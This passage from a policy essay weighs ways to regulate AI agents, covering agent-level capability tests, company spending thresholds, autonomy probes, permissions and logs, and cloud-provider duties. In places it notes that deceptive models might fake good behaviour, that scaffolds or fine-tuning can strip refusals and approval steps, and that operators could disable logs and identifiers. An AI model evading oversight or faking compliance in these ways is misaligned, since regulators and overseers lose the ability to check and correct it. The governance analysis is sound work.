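For dangerous tasks, the odds of success are probably the best of these measures. A rise from 2% to 6% is only four percentage points, but an attacker who can keep trying will need about a third as many attempts. Still, tripling a tiny chance of success may not make an agent dangerous, so a sensible trigger would require both a large gain in the odds on tests of dangerous skills and a minimum score on those tests.

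The tests would also have to be large. If an agent succeeds about half the time and each scaffold runs on n separate tasks, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n)

With 100 tasks, a regulator could be confident only of a difference between two scaffolds larger than about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 tasks, that threshold falls to about 4 points. Running both scaffolds on the same tasks would usually lower it further. The regulator should also measure each new version's gain against the same reference scaffold. If it compared each version only with the one before, a company could improve its agent slightly every week and never trigger the rule.

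A regulator could detect breaches by buying the product and running the tests itself, though this wouldn't work for agents that aren't on sale. A company might also try to split its agent into parts that each look harmless. According to Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 address this by treating linked modules as one system if together they influence a high-risk decision. The draft doesn't cover risks that emerge when agents under separate control interact.

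Hacker and Holweg argue against a new category mainly because they think most of an agent's risk comes from its model, and the model's provider already has to foresee what agents will do with it. They say a second assessment would duplicate that work, and small companies would bear much of the cost. They also say other laws cover some of the remaining risk, including product liability rules and the Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties begin in December 2027. They see "no major urgency" for reform, but think the case for it could grow as agents become more independent of any one model.

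The best reply, which the paper itself lists as an argument in favour, is that a model's provider can't examine tools and memory that somebody else adds later. If the model is below the systemic-risk threshold, its provider may have no duty to assess such risks. A law could limit the cost by requiring a short screening test from most builders and a full assessment only when an agent scores above a set level.

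### The company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers as companies. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. They estimate that five to ten firms in the United States develop frontier systems.

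Under this approach, a new scaffold could trigger a duty even if the underlying model had not changed. In one example, a covered company would report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model or system it was training, storing or deploying. It might also have to report, between those dates, any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable. Building an existing model into a new system could be such a decision, so the duty would not depend on whether the result was legally a "new model".

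Ball and Ramakrishnan don't specify what the other duties should be. They describe a range from simple disclosure to the licences and constant inspections that nuclear power plants face. In between, a law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside audits before especially risky decisions.

They also give several reasons to move away from training compute. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the computing power used to generate artificial training data, or used in a failed training run that the developer restarts. If models keep learning after release, it is unclear where training ends. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. A trigger based on research spending avoids these problems, and company-wide duties can cover risks that aren't properties of a model, such as an employee sabotaging safety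 systems.

Rules could apply to companies instead of models. Many US banking rules already apply to the institution, because a failure in its processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. US drug regulation deals with one product at a time, since a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. An agent that acquires new tools and memories is more like the bank's product than the drug, because its risks can change after release.

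A regulator could examine a company's accounts to check whether it is covered, and use audits and reports from employees to look for breaches. A developer might try to evade the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms.

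Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that the proposed $1 billion spending threshold covers too little. If dangerous capabilities spread, models well behind the frontier could help many people do serious harm, and the companies that trained them might spend far less than $1 billion. Based on the figures Heim and Koessler used, computing power for a training run at the EU's threshold for systemic risk might now cost about $3 million, or 0.3% of the proposed spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier, but maintain that the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

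This is a good reason not to abolish compute thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves leave some room for rules about models and uses. They suggest a hybrid as a possible intermediate step, in which training one very large model would trigger the law, but the duties would cover the company's activities as a whole. California's SB 53 already works partly like this, since a large developer's framework has to cover its internal use of models.

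### The agent's autonomy

A small, cheap model with permission to act unsupervised may cause more trouble than a large one that only answers questions. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose to measure and limit an agent's agency separately from its intelligence. They divide agency into three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks.
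- Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking a person for guidance.
- Goal persistence is how long it pursues a goal despite obstacles.

They would take the measurements inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers train to estimate some property from those numbers. If h is the activations at one layer and v is the direction associated with, say, goal persistence, software can change the property while the model runs:

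h ← h + αv

A positive α should make the model more persistent and a negative one less so. The software would adjust α until a second probe gave the desired reading, on a scale from −1 to 1. Earlier researchers used a similar method to read and change a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and social class. Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested their own method on agency.

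If the method works, developers would have to test their agents before deployment and keep the readings under a limit set for each field, with lower limits for sensitive uses such as power grids. An absolute ceiling could also apply to every agent. Insurers could charge more for agents with high readings. A regulator would look for breaches by repeating the tests under conditions designed to push the agent past its limit. Boddy and Joseph argue that these internal readings would be harder for a deceptive model to fake than good behaviour.

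But probes can miss autonomy that comes from the scaffold. Suppose a model stops after one failed attempt, and a programmer puts it in a loop that restarts it with the error message every time it stops. The agent may now pursue a goal for days, while the probe still shows a model that stops easily. A start-up that rents its model also couldn't use probes without the developer's help, because it can't see the activations. A regulator would therefore also have to measure the whole agent's behaviour.

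Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, takes this outside view. It rates agents from level 1 to 5 by how general their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and which tools and environments they can reach. At levels 1 and 2, the user would remain liable for most harm. Responsibility would start to shift towards developers at levels 3 and 4, and they would bear more of it at level 5 because the user has little control.

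This approach is based on British law on automated vehicles, under which a person in the driving seat isn't criminally liable for how the car drives itself. After an accident, courts would use the scale to help decide who pays for the harm, with the agent's logs as evidence. The scale doesn't require anyone to test an agent before release. Interface also suggests compulsory logs of agents' decisions, and insurance that compensates victims first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible.

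Autonomy could also trigger stricter duties in advance. Nugteren discusses a proposal by Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo for a "Risk Jump", in which a high degree of autonomy would automatically make a system high-risk under the AI Act, whatever field it was used in. The start-up's bug-fixing agent might then face the high-risk rules for the first time. Nugteren thinks the idea deserves serious consideration but would also take into account the agent's tools and whether it can start tasks without a prompt.

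Rules based on autonomy are hard to apply because a user can change an agent's autonomy in a second by choosing to approve all its actions in advance. A regulator could deal with this by rating each product at the highest level of autonomy its settings allow and requiring a record of who changes the settings. Autonomy is also only weakly related to danger, and that problem is harder to solve. An agent that controls the temperature in a greenhouse might run unsupervised for a year without hurting anyone, while one that asks permission at every step could help a criminal write malware.

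### Permissions, identities and logs

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and digital development agency, IMDA, distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of actions it has permission to take. An agent that can only read a database has a smaller action-space than one that can also change it, even if both decide for themselves what to do next.

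The framework advises organisations to limit the tools and systems each agent can reach, and to give agents identities so that people can trace their actions. A person should approve high-stakes or irreversible steps, and organisations should regularly check that this approval still works, because people tend to trust automated systems too readily. Before deployment, organisations should test how accurately the agent carries out whole tasks, uses tools and follows policies. They should then introduce it gradually and monitor it. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a later version treats access controls, human approvals and logging as core components of an agent, and now also covers risks from using third parties' agents.

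Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that following this guidance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A binding version could apply whenever an organisation gives an agent the power to change something outside a test environment, such as a bank balance or a customer's files. The organisation would have to restrict the agent's permissions, identify it to others and keep logs. The rules could also require companies that sell software for coordinating agents to build in these functions.

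Hacker and Holweg argue for more oversight of this coordinating software, which they call the orchestration layer. It divides a task among several agents, passes information between them and can pause for a person's approval. But none of their six proposals puts a duty on the software's maker. For high-risk uses, they would set minimum intervals for human review of autonomous agents and require a written record of each review.

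Hacker and Holweg's closest proposal to a permission rule concerns contracts. A company would choose a standard grade of authority for its agent, show it to people as a traffic-light colour, and publish it in a form that other software can read. Their example is a chatbot on Air Canada's website that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, for which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. If the airline had given clear notice that the chatbot could sell ordinary tickets but not grant discounts, any discount it promised would have been void. Hacker and Holweg would also bar agents from concluding some deals, such as the sale of a company's core assets, or require extra safeguards for those deals.

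Rules for how models work together could catch failures that are rare when each model works alone. Nugteren cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone.

A regulator would look for breaches by reading logs and checking whether the software blocks actions the agent has no permission to take. Logs are much harder to use when several companies' agents work together. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that existing audit rules assume one application and one transaction, but an investigator of such a system must match records from different components, clocks and organisations. The cause of a failure can be hard to find even with full logs. In research that Nugteren cites, a leading AI system identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time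 and the exact step only 14.2%. Human experts spent more than 30 hours on the logs and marked 15% to 30% of cases as uncertain.

Reid and colleagues find that the available controls depend on who governs the agents. A single organisation that runs every agent in a system can impose permissions and logs on all of them. Organisations that share an environment need common rules, and on the open internet they depend on public infrastructure that none of them controls.

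Anyone who controls a scaffold can delete its identifier and switch off its logs. That would matter less if banks, email providers and code-hosting sites refused access to unidentified agents, because deleting the identifier would then make an agent less useful. But IMDA notes that an agent with a browser can do anything a person can do with one, so a website may not be able to tell it from a human customer. Identity rules would work better for companies that want to be recognised than for criminals using stolen passwords.

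### The cloud provider

Agents need computing power every time they run, and many people rent it from cloud providers. A law could require these providers to verify the identity of customers who use more than a set amount of inference compute, record that use, and cut off a customer if a court or regulator orders it. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a similar rule for training, which would have required cloud companies to check the identities of their foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

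It is harder to write such a rule for inference, because a dangerous run can be very small. Running a model takes roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token. If an agent uses a model with 70 billion parameters and processes 50 million tokens, the limit in McFadyen and colleagues' hacking exercises, the total is

2 × (7 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^7) = 7 × 10^18 FLOP

This is less than a millionth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A top graphics processor that manages 4 × 10^14 operations per second would finish the run in about five hours. Generating text is often much less efficient, but even at a tenth of the speed, the run would take only two days. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover a very large number of ordinary customers.

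Cloud providers also can't easily see what a customer is doing. A company that hosts a model and sells access to it can read the requests, but one that rents out bare machines may know only how many processors the customer uses and for how long. An agent searching for software flaws could show the same pattern of use as one translating novels. To tell them apart, the provider would have to inspect the customer's data, which might include medical records or trade secrets. Customers could encrypt some of that data, move to a provider in another country, or split the work among several accounts.

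Lawmakers could avoid most of the intrusion by requiring providers to check identities and keep usage records, and by letting investigators see private data only with a court's permission. A regulator could find breaches by comparing a provider's bills with its reports. Identity checks and usage records would help investigators find someone running thousands of agents at once, and trace an attacker afterwards. They would do little to prevent a small attack, so they make more sense as an addition to other rules than as a substitute.

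### Has any government adopted binding rules for agents?

The AI laws of the EU, California, New York and South Korea contain no separate set of binding duties for agents, and Singapore's framework is voluntary. Another country, such as China, may have adopted binding rules for agents by December 2026.

Regulators have already interpreted some general rules for agents. Under the AI Act, people have a right to know when they are interacting with an AI system. Nugteren reports that the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 apply this right to agents that exchange actions as well as words. If a provider can't reliably tell whether its agent will deal with a person, the agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever such contact is likely.

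Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* recommends that policymakers gather evidence before they write prescriptive rules, because it is still unclear how people will use agents and with what effects. It suggests trials of new systems under a regulator's supervision. The lack of evidence is a stronger argument against fixed limits on autonomy, which nobody yet knows how to set, than against duties to keep logs and report new capabilities. Those duties would produce much of the missing evidence, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think producing such evidence is perhaps the main purpose of frontier regulation for now.

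### The options in the three cases

The table shows whether each kind of rule would affect the start-up with a rented model, the individual with a downloaded one, and the developer that uses an agent internally.

| Rule attaches to | Start-up | Individual | Internal agent | Effect on model-level rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled agent | Yes, if the gain is large enough | On paper, but almost impossible to enforce | Yes, if the law covers internal use | Adds to them |
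| Company | No, but the model's developer is probably covered | No | Yes, if the developer spends enough | Replaces compute as the main trigger |
| Autonomy | Yes, though internal measurements need the developer's help | Can remove any limit | Yes, with full access for testing | Adds to them |
| Permissions and logs | Yes | Only where outside services demand identification | Yes, but outsiders need a right to inspect | Adds to them |
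| Cloud provider | Partly, through whoever hosts the model or the agent | No, if the agent runs at home | Only if the developer rents its computers | Adds to them |

A duty to control permissions and keep logs seems the most practical for the start-up. It already decides which tools its agent can use, and its customers have their own reasons to want a record of what the agent did. Following such a rule wouldn't show whether a new scaffold had made the agent good at breaking into computers, so the start-up would still need a capability test. Ten employees might manage that if they could use the model developer's tests and expertise. Hacker and Holweg propose a related duty to cooperate, under which a model's provider would have to give information to a company whose agent becomes high-risk.

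The company-based rule suits the internal agent best because it doesn't depend on a product, a customer or a release. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets. The danger might come partly from the firm's other models, its trading strategies or its staff, and a report on the model alone could miss all of these. Regular reports would still depend on the company's honesty unless inspectors could look at the agent and its logs.

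### The individual with a downloaded model

Each option relies on someone a regulator can identify and observe. An individual who runs an open-weight model at home has no large research budget, no cloud account and no product that an inspector can buy. They can also remove approval steps from the scaffold and fine-tune the weights until a limit on the model's persistence stops working. A law could forbid all this, but a regulator would probably learn of a breach only after the agent had done damage.

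Stricter enforcement would mean controlling who may possess a capable model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such laws might be conceivable if very dangerous capabilities became widespread, but they warn of serious risks to personal liberty. They also doubt that the laws would work without close cooperation between countries, because a developer anywhere can publish weights for people elsewhere to download.

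The last good opportunity to prevent misuse is when the developer decides whether to release the weights. Before deciding, it can test the model with strong scaffolds and with fine-tuning that removes its refusals. If the results are worrying, it can keep the weights private and rent out access, which lets it monitor requests and block accounts. It can also postpone the release and give the model first to people who defend important computer systems.

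A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, but an agent may get that knowledge elsewhere. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that doesn't know any secret biological data and a much weaker model that does. The two could be very dangerous together even if neither is alone. An individual could do something similar by connecting a safe-looking model to a specialised database.

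Postponing release gives only temporary protection. If prices keep falling tenfold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, an attack that costs $100,000 in computing power today would cost $1,000 in two years. By then, another developer may also have published a similar model.

Governments and companies can use that time to make attacks less likely to succeed. Ball and Ramakrishnan call for massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure if dangerous capabilities spread, including wide use of frontier models for defence. A bug-fixing agent like the start-up's could search a water company's software for flaws before an attacker does. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request against known dangerous sequences. These defences work without anyone knowing who has downloaded which model, but they take time to put in place. A six-month delay before publishing the weights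 helps the water company only if somebody fixes its software in that time.
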